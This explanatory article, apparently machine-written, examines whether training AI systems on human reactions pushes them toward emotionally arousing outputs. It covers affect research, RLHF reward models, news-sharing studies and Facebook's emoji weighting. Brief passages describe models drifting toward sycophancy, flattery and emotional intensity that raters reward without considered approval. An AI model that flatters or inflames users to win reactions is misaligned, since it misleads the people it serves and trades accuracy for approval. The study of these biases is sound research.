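# Why training AI on human reactions favours emotionally arousing outputs

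## Arousal, valence and training on feedback

Developers often train chatbots, image generators and recommendation systems on human reactions, meaning any responses to an output that a computer can log, such as hearts, thumbs, votes, clicks, shares, replies or return visits. People react partly because they think an output is good and partly because it stirs them. In psychology, arousal is how activated or calm an emotional state is. Excitement, anger and fear are high in arousal, while contentment and sadness are low. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is, regardless of its intensity. If reactions depend partly on arousal, a system optimised to collect them may drift toward emotional intensity, and may do so without any gain in considered approval, the judgement people would make after reflection and with knowledge of the consequences.

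The claim describes a tendency, and it could fail for several reasons. People might react to calm outputs as readily as to intense ones, or they might prefer an intense output because it is better. A developer might also notice that outputs are becoming more intense and correct this. The evidence is limited too, because much of the research on AI systems measures positive tone, enthusiasm or emojis, and a chatbot that has become more cheerful has changed in valence but not necessarily in arousal.

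### Russell's circle of emotions

The circumplex model is the usual map of valence and arousal. Russell (1980) proposed it in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arguing that emotions lie around a circle whose horizontal axis runs from displeasure to pleasure and whose vertical axis runs from sleepiness to high arousal. Each emotion's position is an angle, with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, pure arousal at 90° and distress at 135°, then misery, depression and sleepiness, and finally contentment at 315°. Russell was opposing the prevailing view that sadness, anxiety, elation and other emotions were six to twelve independent quantities.

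To test the idea, Russell asked 36 students to sort 28 emotion words into those eight categories, and then to arrange the categories in a circle with opposites facing each other. Ten of the 36 produced exactly the predicted order. A second group of students sorted the 28 words by similarity, and other raters scored each word for pleasure and for arousal. The three methods produced nearly the same map of the words, with each map accounting for about 95% of the variation in the others.

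The table below shows where six everyday emotions fall on the map. Its last two columns are the cosine and sine of the angle, so both range from −1 to +1. Russell plotted anger and fear in the upper left but did not print their angles.

| Emotion | Angle | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 48.6° | +0.66 | +0.75 |
| Happy | 7.8° | +0.99 | +0.14 |
| Calm | 316.2° | +0.72 | −0.69 |
| Sad | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 |
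| Angry | between 90° and 180° | negative | positive |
| Afraid | between 90° and 180° | negative | positive |

Happiness is defined almost entirely by valence and is just above the midpoint for arousal. Excitement and anger are both above the midpoint, though one is pleasant and the other unpleasant. When 343 students described their own mood that day, sadness moved closer to the midpoint for arousal, so the word indicated displeasure more clearly than low arousal.

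### One answer, written four ways

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they missed two weeks of training because of illness, and asks whether they can still run a ten-kilometre race on Sunday. The advice is yes, if they take the first half slowly. A writer can give that advice in four tones.

| | Calm | Intense |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | "Yes, you can run it. Take the first half slowly and you should have a nice morning out." | "YES! You can absolutely run it! Take the first half slowly and crossing that line will feel incredible!" |
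| Unpleasant | "You can run it. Take the first half slowly, though it will probably be a tiring and rather dull morning." | "You can run it, but it is going to HURT! Take the first half slowly or the second half will be hell!" |

Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) did much the same with greetings in *Don't Get Too Excited*, a study of emotional expression in chatbots. They prepared one greeting for each of 25 combinations of valence and arousal, from "Oh it's you again. Why bother?" to "Hello! Wow, I'm thrilled you're here!"

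Answers in the same row of the table differ mainly in arousal, and answers in the same column differ mainly in valence. Few real comparisons separate the two this well. If raters choose the intense, pleasant answer over the calm, unpleasant one, it is unclear whether they chose it for being pleasant or for being intense. The same is true of most comparisons between an enthusiastic chatbot and a flat one. Even the table doesn't separate them completely, since "incredible" is both more intense and more pleasant than "nice".

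### Why the axes are hard to tell apart

Across Russell's 28 words, ratings of pleasure and arousal correlated at only .03. A correlation near zero rules out only a straight-line relation. Arousal could still rise toward both ends of the valence scale, because the downward trend in one half would cancel the upward trend in the other.

In *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) found that words tend to be more arousing the more pleasant or unpleasant they are. More than 1,800 people rated the words on nine-point scales. The correlation between pleasantness and arousal was .273 among clearly pleasant words and −.293 among clearly unpleasant ones, so a plot of the relation looks like a U or a V. Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, and exceptions are easy to find. For example, raters found "librarian"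 pleasant but completely unarousing. They found "firefighter" pleasant and arousing, and "police officer" unpleasant and arousing.

The V-shaped relationship between valence and arousal is clearer in material chosen for its emotional force. In *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device*, a study of facial muscle activity, viewers gave unpleasant videos a mean arousal rating of 6.67 out of 9, neutral videos 3.42 and pleasant videos 5.88.

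People's own feelings fit the pattern less well. In *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013) analysed eight data sets of reactions to photographs and paintings, remembered emotions, and moods reported at random moments of the day. Seven of the eight showed a V on average. Valence explained 34% of the variation in arousal for the averaged photograph ratings but only 1% for moods in daily life. Individuals also differed widely. For most participants, feeling good meant feeling excited and feeling bad meant feeling stressed or irritated. For others, feeling good meant feeling relaxed and feeling bad meant feeling down, and for others still, valence and arousal were unrelated. Kuppens and colleagues therefore rejected the common shortcut of treating arousal as the intensity of a pleasant or unpleasant feeling.

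A larger survey further weakens the case for the V. Yik, Mues and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Valence and Arousal in Samples Across the Globe*, asked 8,590 people in 33 societies about a moment from the previous day. Neither a symmetric V nor independence between valence and arousal fitted the answers. In the pooled data, arousal rose with pleasant feelings but not with unpleasant ones. Across societies, valence explained between 5% (Finland) and 43% (Beijing) of the variation in arousal. In the *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)*, however, people rated unpleasant words as more arousing than pleasant ones. The V is best read as a pattern in averages that is strongest for stimuli researchers chose for their emotional content.

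Some of the disagreement comes from how questionnaires ask about valence. *How are you feeling?* (2013) compared two ways of asking. When people rated valence on a single scale from negative to positive, it was largely separable from arousal. When they instead rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings on separate scales, the sum of the two ratings was equivalent to felt arousal. *Does it matter how you ask?* repeated the comparison with pictures of undramatic everyday scenes, and the sum explained 65% of the variation in arousal ratings. Researchers studying feedback therefore have to control for both how positive an output sounds and how far it lies from neutral in either direction, or they may attribute an effect of strong valence to arousal.

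### Measuring arousal in text

The simplest instrument is a list of words rated by people. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025), one of the largest, covers 55,001 English words and phrases. About eight people rated each term from −3 to 3, and Mohammad averaged the ratings and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. For arousal, Mohammad asked raters whether people associate the term with being "active, aroused, stimulated, excited, jittery, alert" or with the opposite. He told them to ignore sentiment, and gave "flower" as an example of a positive, inactive term and "murderer" as a negative, active one.

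To score a text, a researcher averages the scores of its words, counting each word as often as it occurs. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) scored Twitter and Weibo posts this way with the earlier edition of the list, and noted that the V shape appears in the list itself. The method is transparent and requires little computation, but it ignores word order, capitals and exclamation marks, which account for much of the difference between the calm and intense answers about the race. Mohammad warns against drawing conclusions about any single sentence from its words, and recommends comparing large bodies of text.

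The other common instrument is a trained regressor, a language model fitted to predict human ratings of whole passages. It can in principle pick up punctuation and context. Fazzi and colleagues used an existing regressor, trained on 34 data sets in 13 languages, to score replies from 12 open-weight chat models instructed to speak in specified emotional states. For the best performer, Llama 3 given a few example utterances, the requested and measured values correlated at .75 for valence and .59 for arousal. Either model could have lowered these correlations, the chat model by not expressing the requested emotion or the regressor by not detecting what was expressed. Across chat models, the replies tended to be more pleasant and less aroused than requested.

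Regression models are consistently worse at predicting arousal than valence. *LogSigma at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) describes a system that scores texts such as restaurant reviews and political comments in several languages. The correlation between its predictions and human ratings averaged .837 for valence and .546 for arousal, and was lower for arousal in all 15 data sets. In some of them, however, the absolute errors were larger for valence. This happens when human arousal scores bunch together, leaving little variation to predict, so part of the gap may come from the texts rather than the system.

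Human ratings of arousal can also be less reliable than ratings of valence, depending on the question raters are asked. Researchers test reliability by randomly splitting the raters into two halves and correlating the halves' average scores. Warriner and colleagues obtained .914 for valence but only .689 for arousal. Mohammad obtained .99 and .98 with fewer raters per word, so the number of raters cannot explain the difference. It probably arose because Mohammad discarded annotators who got too many control questions wrong, and because the two studies asked different questions. Mohammad asked what most English speakers would associate with a word, while Warriner and colleagues asked people how they themselves felt on reading it and told them to go by their first reaction. People seem to agree far more about which words are exciting than about how excited they feel when they read them.

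Noise of this sort makes real effects look small, because a measure's reliability limits the correlations it can show. With the reliabilities from Warriner and colleagues, the standard correction implies that a true correlation of .30 with some reaction would appear as about .29 for valence and .25 for arousal. Where valence and arousal overlap, an analysis that includes both will tend to attribute some of arousal's effect to valence, because valence is measured more reliably.

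Those two questions also separate expressed arousal, which is in the text, from felt arousal, which is in the reader. "The scan shows a tumour" is a calm sentence that can leave its reader shaking, while "YES! You can absolutely run it!" is an excited one that may leave its reader unmoved. Fazzi and colleagues cite an experiment with virtual humans in which participants felt the intended valence but recognised the intended arousal without feeling it. Word lists and regressors can be applied to any transcript, but for chatbot outputs they mostly estimate expressed arousal. The psychological version of the claim, that people react because something has stirred them, depends on felt arousal. A weaker version doesn't, since raters may just like lively prose, and training on their choices would still favour more of it.

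### From reactions to a trained model

Developers usually train language models on such choices with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person reacts to them. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several interfaces for collecting these reactions. A paid annotator or an ordinary user may see two answers side by side and pick one, which yields a preference pair. A chat application may show a thumb up and a thumb down under a single answer, and image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and log which one the user selects. Some annotators grade how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but before training, developers commonly reduce the grade to a binary signal that records only which answer the annotator preferred. The signal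 doesn't include the reason for the choice, and the preferred answer may still be bad.

People cannot judge every answer a model will ever write, so developers train a second model to predict their judgements. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula connects rewards with choices:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose 100 raters compare the two pleasant answers about the race and 60 choose the intense one, A. Solving the formula for the gap gives rA − rB = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The predicted win rate depends only on this gap, so equal rewards give 50%, and adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted probabilities fit the choices in the data as closely as possible.

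The advice in that pair was identical, so the whole gap of 0.405 comes from tone. A reward model fitted to many such pairs can learn to give extra reward for exclamation marks or words like "incredible", and it will then do the same for answers no person has seen.

The last step trains the policy, the model that writes the answers. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A score gap of 0.405 has the same effect whether it comes from tone or from better advice. How far the policy moves toward intensity depends on how strongly the developer optimises for the score. Some algorithms, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learn from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and don't need pairs of answers.

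Lambert lists several rater biases that pass through this process into finished models. Raters prefer longer answers, give too much weight to an answer's opening words, and favour sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. The list does not include a preference for arousal. Developers find the length bias relatively easy to detect and correct. They can count emojis and exclamation marks as easily as words, but that count would miss an alarming sentence with plain punctuation.

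## What makes people share, click and respond

Researchers were studying whether people respond more to emotionally arousing material well before companies trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most of them studied news and social media, where people react by emailing, retweeting, commenting and clicking. Rating a chatbot's answer is a different act, so their results apply to AI training only by analogy, but they do test the premise that arousal makes readers more likely to respond.

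### The most-emailed articles

The usual starting point is Berger and Milkman's *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), a study of which New York Times articles readers emailed to one another. From 30 August to 30 November 2008, a program visited the newspaper's home page every 15 minutes and recorded every article on it, along with the newspaper's list of the articles readers had emailed most in the past 24 hours. Of the 6,956 articles collected, 20% reached the list. Because the data included the articles that few people forwarded, Berger and Milkman could separate what readers chose to pass on from what editors offered them.

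They measured valence with a computer program that counted words from a list of 7,630 that human readers had classed as positive or negative. An article's positivity was its percentage of positive words minus its percentage of negative ones, and its emotionality was the sum of the two percentages. For specific emotions, people rated a random sample of 2,566 articles on how much each evoked awe, anger, anxiety or sadness, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Three raters who did not know the hypothesis scored each article for each emotion, and they agreed fairly well. "What Red Ink? Wall Street Paid Hefty Bonuses" scored high for anger, and "Maimed on 9/11, Trying to Be Whole Again" scored high for sadness. Articles outside the sample received the average score.

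In this part of the study, Berger and Milkman inferred arousal from the emotions rather than measuring it, counting awe, anger and anxiety as high in arousal and sadness as low.

An article may also spread simply because many people see it. Berger and Milkman therefore controlled for the hours an article spent in each of seven regions of the home page, its place in the printed paper, and the time and day it appeared. They also controlled for its length and reading difficulty, the author's gender, and the author's fame, which they estimated from Google hits. Finally, they controlled for how useful, interesting and surprising raters found the article.

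With all these controls, an article one standard deviation above average for anger was 34% more likely than an average article to reach the list. The increase was 30% for awe and 21% for anxiety, while an article one standard deviation above average for sadness was 16% less likely to reach the list. The paper's text describes the figures for anger and awe as changes in odds, but its chart labels them as changes in probability, which fits the regression coefficients. Since 20% of articles reached the list overall, a 34% increase puts the angrier article's chance at about 27%.

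Berger and Milkman calculate that an article would need another 2.9 hours as the lead story to gain as much. However, usefulness had the same coefficient as awe (.34), so readers were not forwarding articles only because they found them exciting. Emotion also left most of the outcome unexplained. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, a model with only positivity, emotionality and the four emotions scored .07, and adding placement and the other controls raised the score to .28.

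The result for sadness is the least secure of the four. When Berger and Milkman controlled for an article's topic, such as health or opinion, the effects of awe, anger and anxiety remained clear, but the effect of sadness shrank and was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The study period was also unusual because it covered the financial crisis and a US presidential election. Both articles the paper lists as examples of high anger are about payments by financial firms.

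### Why valence is not enough

Positive articles spread more overall, and one standard deviation more positivity raised an article's chance of reaching the list by 13%. People may like to pass on good news, perhaps because it cheers the recipient or reflects well on the sender. But valence alone doesn't easily explain why anger increased sharing while sadness reduced it. Anger, anxiety and sadness are all unpleasant, so a preference for good news should reduce sharing for all three, while a preference for bad news, or for anything far from neutral, should increase it. Valence could have opposite effects for anger and sadness only if one were much more unpleasant than the other, and even then, the analysis had already held the balance of positive and negative words constant.

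Anger involves more arousal than sadness. Berger and Milkman argue that arousal prepares people to act, and forwarding an article is an action. Someone furious about bankers' bonuses is readier to act than someone saddened by an injury, who is inclined to do nothing.

Anger also differs from sadness in that it usually has a target, and a reader may forward an infuriating article to recruit allies against that target. Awe was the only pleasant emotion the raters scored, so the newspaper data cannot show whether contentment, which is pleasant and calm, reduces sharing as sadness does.

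Berger and Milkman followed up with three experiments. Each participant read one of two versions of a story, then rated how likely they were to share it and how active, fired up and energetic they felt. Both measures ran from 1 to 7. The arrows in the table point from the less emotional version to the more emotional one.

| Story | Participants | Emotion | Willingness to share | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
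| A pork sausage company hires a farmer, or a rabbi, as its spokesperson | 49 | Amusement | 2.92 → 3.97 | 2.92 → 3.73 |
| An airline damages a band's guitars and helps to pay, or refuses | 45 | Anger | 3.37 → 5.71 | 3.00 → 4.48 |
| A woman injures her hands in a fall at the office, or in the 11 September attacks | 47 | Sadness | 3.80 → 2.39 | 3.89 → 2.75 |

The sadness experiment is the most informative because it suggests that stronger emotion doesn't always make a story more compelling. People were much less keen to share the sadder version.

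In all three experiments, differences in arousal statistically accounted for the differences in willingness to share. This does not establish that arousal caused the differences, because the experimenters varied the story and only measured the arousal. People who like a story enough to share it may also report feeling livelier. For anger, the statistical test was borderline (p = .05). Only around two dozen people read each version, yet the reported statistics imply gaps in willingness to share of about one standard deviation or more. Effects that large are rare in psychology, and published results from small samples tend to exaggerate effects. The experiments also measured only what participants said they would do, not whether they actually shared the stories.

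*The Secret to Online Success* describes a later project with a much larger sample, in which Milkman and Berger asked more than 800 scientists to summarise a recent finding of their own. More than 7,000 lay readers each read one summary and said how likely they were to share it. Readers said they were more likely to share the more positive and more emotional summaries, even when two co-authors had described the same finding. Wording can therefore affect sharing when the facts stay the same. However, the project measured positive tone and emotionality, and a summary can be emotional without being arousing.

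### Arousal from an unrelated source

One way to isolate the effect of arousal on sharing is to produce the arousal with something other than the story. *Arousal increases social transmission of information* (Berger, 2011) reports two experiments that did this, and the Association for Psychological Science describes them in *Why Do We Share Stories, News, and Information With Others?* In both, students believed they were taking part in two unrelated studies.

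In one experiment, 93 students watched video clips that made them anxious, amused, sad or content. They then saw an emotionally neutral article and video, and said how willing they were to share them. Students in the high-arousal states, anxiety and amusement, were more willing to share than those in the low-arousal states, sadness and contentment. Unlike the newspaper study, this experiment included contentment.

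In the other, 40 students either sat still or jogged in place for about a minute. They then read a neutral online article, which they could email to anyone they wanted, and the joggers were more likely to email it. This is the clearest evidence in the literature on sharing that arousal has some effect of its own, because the arousal came from jogging and not from anything in the article.

Later experiments did not find that effect. *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* reports two replications, with 111 and 160 participants, that used the same exercise but asked about sharing on social media. Exercise did not affect willingness to share in either replication.

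With about 20 people in each group, the original experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was around 0.9 standard deviations. For the replications, that figure was about half a standard deviation, so they are good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. The replications also measured whether people said they were willing to post, whereas the original measured whether they sent an email. Their conclusion covers only incidental arousal, meaning arousal that comes from something other than the material.

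The failure to replicate matters less for AI training than it might seem, because an emotionally arousing chatbot answer can itself arouse raters, who don't need any arousal left over from a jog. But the theory loses its best means of separating arousal from everything else that distinguishes anger from sadness. The remaining evidence comes from material whose emotion and content vary together, or from moods that differ in more than arousal. It supports a moderate effect of certain high-arousal emotions on sharing, but it is still uncertain whether arousal causes that effect.

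### Moral words, retweets and replies

Research on Twitter shifted attention from arousal to morality. In 2017 Brady and colleagues analysed tweets about contentious topics and counted moral-emotional words, which are words found in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, they found that each such word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets. The theory of moral contagion is that moral language signals which group the writer belongs to, while emotional language motivates people to share. Arousal may well be part of that motivation, but the word counts do not measure it.

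Researchers dispute how robust the finding is. Nobody assigned the words to the tweets at random, so something else about the tweets or their authors could explain the retweets. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, cite a study of Twitter popularity in which a model using only information about the author achieved around half the predictive performance of the best model. In a large data set, even a meaningless feature can correlate with retweets, so one check is to compare moral-emotional words with an absurd predictor, such as the number of X's, Y's and Z's in a tweet. *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* lists this comparison among the checks that supported its results.

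In that study, tweets by politicians, journalists and activists drew more hate speech in reply when they contained more moral or moral-emotional words. Purely emotional words raised the odds by only about 2% for politicians and activists, and had no significant effect for journalists. These results count against the theory that emotion alone provokes such replies. They count less strongly against the theory that arousal does, since a dictionary of emotional words includes words for calm feelings as well as agitated ones.

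Negative language is not always shared more. In *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*, each additional positive word in a tweet about a research article was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no detectable effect. This result about valence agrees with the overall advantage of positive articles in the New York Times. Whether positive or negative language is shared more seems to depend on the subject and the audience.

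### Headlines and clicks

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of comparing different authors and topics. Upworthy, an American website that helped to invent clickbait, routinely tested several headlines for the same story by showing them to visitors at random and counting the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, which covered 53,699 headlines and almost 2.8 million clicks. They registered their hypotheses before they had access to the data for the main analysis.

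One of the stories, about a spoof on attitudes to immigrants, was tested with different headlines. One beginning "Spoofers Set Up A Fake Agency To Show How Ridiculous Some People Are" had a click rate of 0.65%, and one beginning "A New Agency Wants To Get Rid Of All Our Favorite Superheroes" had 0.41%. A program scored "fake" and "ridiculous" as negative words and "favorite" as a positive one.

Across all the tests, each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. The difference is small, but it might matter to a publisher with millions of readers.

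Robertson and colleagues also scored headlines for particular emotions, using a different word list. They had predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would all raise clicks. The table compares their results with those from the New York Times. Each figure is the change for a one-standard-deviation increase in the emotion. The New York Times study measured emotion by readers' ratings of the article, while Robertson and colleagues used the share of words in a headline that expressed the emotion, so only the directions of the changes are comparable.

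| Emotion | Arousal | Chance of reaching the most-emailed list | Odds of a click on the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | High | +34% | no clear effect |
| Anxiety or fear | High | +21% | −0.7% |
| Sadness | Low | −16% | +0.7% |

In the headline tests, sadness raised clicks and fear lowered them, the opposite of what we would expect if arousal drove clicks as it seems to drive sharing. The result for anger was inconclusive because the data could not rule out a small effect in either direction. The tests were properly randomised and much larger than any of the sharing experiments, so they are strong evidence against a general rule that more arousing content gets more response.

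Robertson and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the kind of reaction. Clicking is private, while sharing is public and depends on what people want others to think of them, so anger and fear may matter more when there is an audience. This fits their finding that moral words, which were associated with more retweets on Twitter, lowered clicks at Upworthy. But the audience for an emailed article is small, so if an audience makes the difference, even one friend must be enough. When Berger and Milkman asked 343 New York Times readers who they had most recently shared an article with, 42% named friends and 40% relatives.

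Differences in measurement could also explain part of the conflict. Berger and Milkman's raters judged an article's emotional effect, while Robertson and colleagues counted emotional words. The phrase "Heartbreaking Answer" in one Upworthy headline is sad, but it probably made many readers curious. In exploratory analyses, combinations of emotions such as outrage and disapproval raised clicks, although anger words alone did not.

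Robertson and colleagues did not score the headlines for arousal, partly because they thought few suitable word lists existed. Mohammad's list of arousal scores would allow a more direct test than comparing fear with sadness, which differ in more than arousal. Even a clear result for clicks might not apply to chatbots. People who rate an answer have already read it, unlike people deciding whether to click on a headline, and they usually have no audience, unlike people sharing an article.

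### Facebook's points for emoji

Facebook tried rewarding emotional reactions on a very large scale. In 2016 it added love, haha, wow, sad and angry emoji to the like button, and in 2017 it began to rank posts higher for emoji than for likes. Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Reactions Now More Important Than Likes* quoted the company's explanation that a user's emoji was "an even stronger signal that they'd want to see that type of post". Each of the five emoji counted as much as five likes, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, which summarised Washington Post reporting based on internal documents.

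This rewarded expressions of emotion, and only loosely rewarded arousal. A post earned the same credit for an angry face, which suggests high arousal, as for a sad face, which suggests low arousal.

In January 2018 Facebook announced a broader measure that it called meaningful social interactions. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or message 30. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, the company set the points by running experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, then using the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The points therefore reflected, at least in part, how well each reaction encouraged people to keep posting, which is different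 from how much readers valued what they saw.

Arvind Narayanan reconstructs the ranking formula in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. For every post that might appear in a user's feed, a machine-learned model predicted the probability of each kind of interaction. The system multiplied each probability by the points for that interaction, added the results, and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person posting:

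score = closeness × sum of (points × predicted probability)

Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a photograph of a neighbour's garden, a 1% chance of an emoji and a 0.2% chance of a comment. If we ignore closeness, the photograph scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.21. For a post about a political row, the predictions might be 4%, 3% and 1%, which gives 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.49. The political post ranks higher, although the model predicts fewer interactions with it.

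Facebook's system resembled training from human feedback in that a model predicted people's reactions and the system optimised for those predictions. But it only chose among posts that people had already written, so the writers adapted. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's own researchers found publishers and political parties shifting toward outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change to Facebook's system had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that a divisive post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, while material on self-care and animals struggled.

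These accounts describe negative and divisive content rather than arousal, and some come from people with a stake in the ranking. They also concern the whole ranking formula, in which a comment counted six times as much as an emoji reaction. Facebook's data scientists put much of the blame on the weight given to reshares.

Some employees worried about the emoji. One asked whether the five-to-one weighting would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to Nieman Lab (2021), drawing partly on the Washington Post's reporting. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that attracted angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

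Reason (2021) objected that coverage of the documents had neglected the love emoji, which had the same weight as the anger emoji. People used love about 25 times as often, 11 billion times a week compared with 429 million. Across Facebook as a whole, the weighting therefore boosted posts people loved far more than posts that angered them. These figures show that Facebook hadn't singled out anger, but they don't refute the data scientists' finding, which was about the particular posts that drew anger.

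Facebook reversed the weighting in stages. In 2018 it cut the angry emoji from five points to four, The Week reports. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, an index of leaked documents compiled by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal test that used the predicted probability of an angry reaction to reduce the influence of those reactions on ranking. By September 2020, emoji were worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Anger was worth zero, while love and sad were worth two likes each. Comments kept their high weight in 2020, and Narayanan notes that divisive posts reliably get comments.

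Facebook's data scientists found that once angry reactions earned a post no points, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Nieman Lab adds that users were as active on Facebook as before, so the extra points for anger had apparently not increased engagement.

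## Whether a strong reaction means approval

Facebook's ranking formula treated an emoji reaction as a sign that a user wanted more posts of the same kind. This inference can be wrong, because people may mistake their own arousal for liking or feel drawn to something they neither enjoy nor endorse. It can also be right, because some excitement may be part of what makes a post or an answer good. Developers need to know which is happening, because removing the influence of arousal makes the reward data more accurate if raters merely mistake it for liking, but makes the answers worse if raters have good reason to enjoy a lively answer.

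### Mistaking arousal for liking

In 1962 the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that an emotion consists of bodily arousal and a label that people find for it in their surroundings. They told volunteers that the study tested a new drug's effect on eyesight, then injected most of them with adrenaline. Each volunteer spent time with an actor who behaved either playfully or angrily. Volunteers given adrenaline without a warning about side effects reported more of the actor's mood than those who knew what to expect, but not clearly more than those given a placebo. *Construct Accessibility and the Misattribution of Arousal* reports results consistent with the theory among people who exercised and then rated their emotions after a delay, when they no longer had an obvious explanation for their arousal.

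Dutton and Aron (1974), in *Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety*, applied the idea to attraction. Near Vancouver, an attractive woman interviewed men on either a swaying footbridge 230 feet above rocks or a solid bridge 10 feet above a stream. Other men rated their fear at 65 out of 100 on the high bridge and 3 on the low one. The interviewer asked each man to write a short story about a picture, then offered her phone number in case he wanted to hear more about the project. Of the men who took it, 9 of 18 from the high bridge phoned her, compared with 2 of 16 from the low one. The stories from the high bridge also had more sexual content. When the interviewer was a man, the results from the two bridges did not differ significantly.

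Men who choose a frightening bridge may also be bolder about phoning strangers, so Dutton and Aron ran a second study in which every man had chosen the high bridge, but the comparison group had finished crossing at least ten minutes earlier. They report that 13 of 20 men on the bridge phoned, compared with 7 of 23 in the rested group. However, the 20 includes only men who took the woman's number, while the 23 includes four who did not. Among men who took the number, the rates are 65% and 37%, and the difference no longer reaches conventional significance (p ≈ .08). This inconsistency does not affect the difference in the stories. In a third, laboratory study, male students who expected a painful electric shock were more attracted to a woman taking part with them. It made no difference whether she also expected a painful shock, which counts against the theory that men were attracted to the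 woman on the bridge because she looked in need of rescue.

The replication record is poor. FORRT's *Some evidence for heightened sexual attraction under conditions of high anxiety*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one follow-up, by Kenrick and colleagues (1979). They ran four studies, and unpleasant circumstances did not increase attraction in any of them.

Experiments with other sources of arousal have better supported the idea that misattributed arousal affects attraction. *Misattribution of musical arousal increases sexual attraction towards opposite-sex faces in females* reports that women found men's faces more attractive after listening to music. It also summarises earlier work. In one study, people leaving a roller coaster gave a stranger's photograph higher attractiveness ratings than people waiting to board did. In an experiment by White and colleagues, participants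 heard a comedy tape, a tape about a mutilation or an extract from a textbook. The two arousing tapes, the comedy and the mutilation, made them like an attractive woman more and an unattractive woman less.

According to Dolf Zillmann's theory of excitation transfer, from the 1970s, arousal fades slowly, and what is left of it strengthens the response to whatever comes next. This could happen without people deliberately searching for a label for their arousal. In a 1975 experiment, Cantor, Zillmann and Bryant had men exercise and then watch an erotic film at different stages of recovery. The film excited them most when their bodies were still aroused from the exercise but they no longer noticed it.

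If arousal amplifies dislike as well as liking, as White and colleagues found, training on human reactions doesn't favour intense outputs in general. A rater who likes a piece of advice may like it more in an excited tone, but a rater who finds it foolish may judge it more harshly. Training data would tilt toward intensity only to the extent that raters already liked the content. A rater's mistake would be to attribute excitement to a chatbot's advice when it came from the exclamation marks. These experiments make that mistake plausible, but they don't show how often raters make it, because none of them asked people to judge whether a text was useful.

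### Arousal as part of what people enjoy

In *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), the psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that pleasure follows an inverted U as arousal rises. Novelty, complexity, surprise and intensity all raise arousal. A stimulus with little of these qualities leaves people indifferent, a moderate amount pleases them, and too much becomes unpleasant. Berlyne attributed the curve to two brain systems, one producing pleasure and the other aversion. The aversive system needs stronger stimulation to start responding, but its effect eventually outweighs the pleasure.

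On this view, a rater who prefers a lively answer may not be making a mistake. Someone nervous about Sunday's race may want encouragement as much as information, and the excited answer gives both. Even an accurate explanation is worse if it is so dull that the reader stops halfway. Anyone who says that arousal contaminates ratings has to show that raters would reject its influence, and a correlation between arousal and ratings cannot show that.

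Berlyne's curve has a peak, but feedback data may not show where it is. If raters only compare flat answers with moderately lively ones, they will keep choosing the livelier ones, and a reward model trained on those choices may give livelier answers higher scores even past the peak.

A large trial with chatbots found a curve of this shape, though for friendliness rather than arousal. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activations, to make Llama 3.1 70B seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They created five versions by multiplying the vector by different values between −1 and +1. The model was cold and formal at the negative end, while at the positive end it joked, professed emotions, claimed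 experiences of its own and disclosed more and more about itself. They randomly assigned 1,996 British adults to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half discussed government policy.

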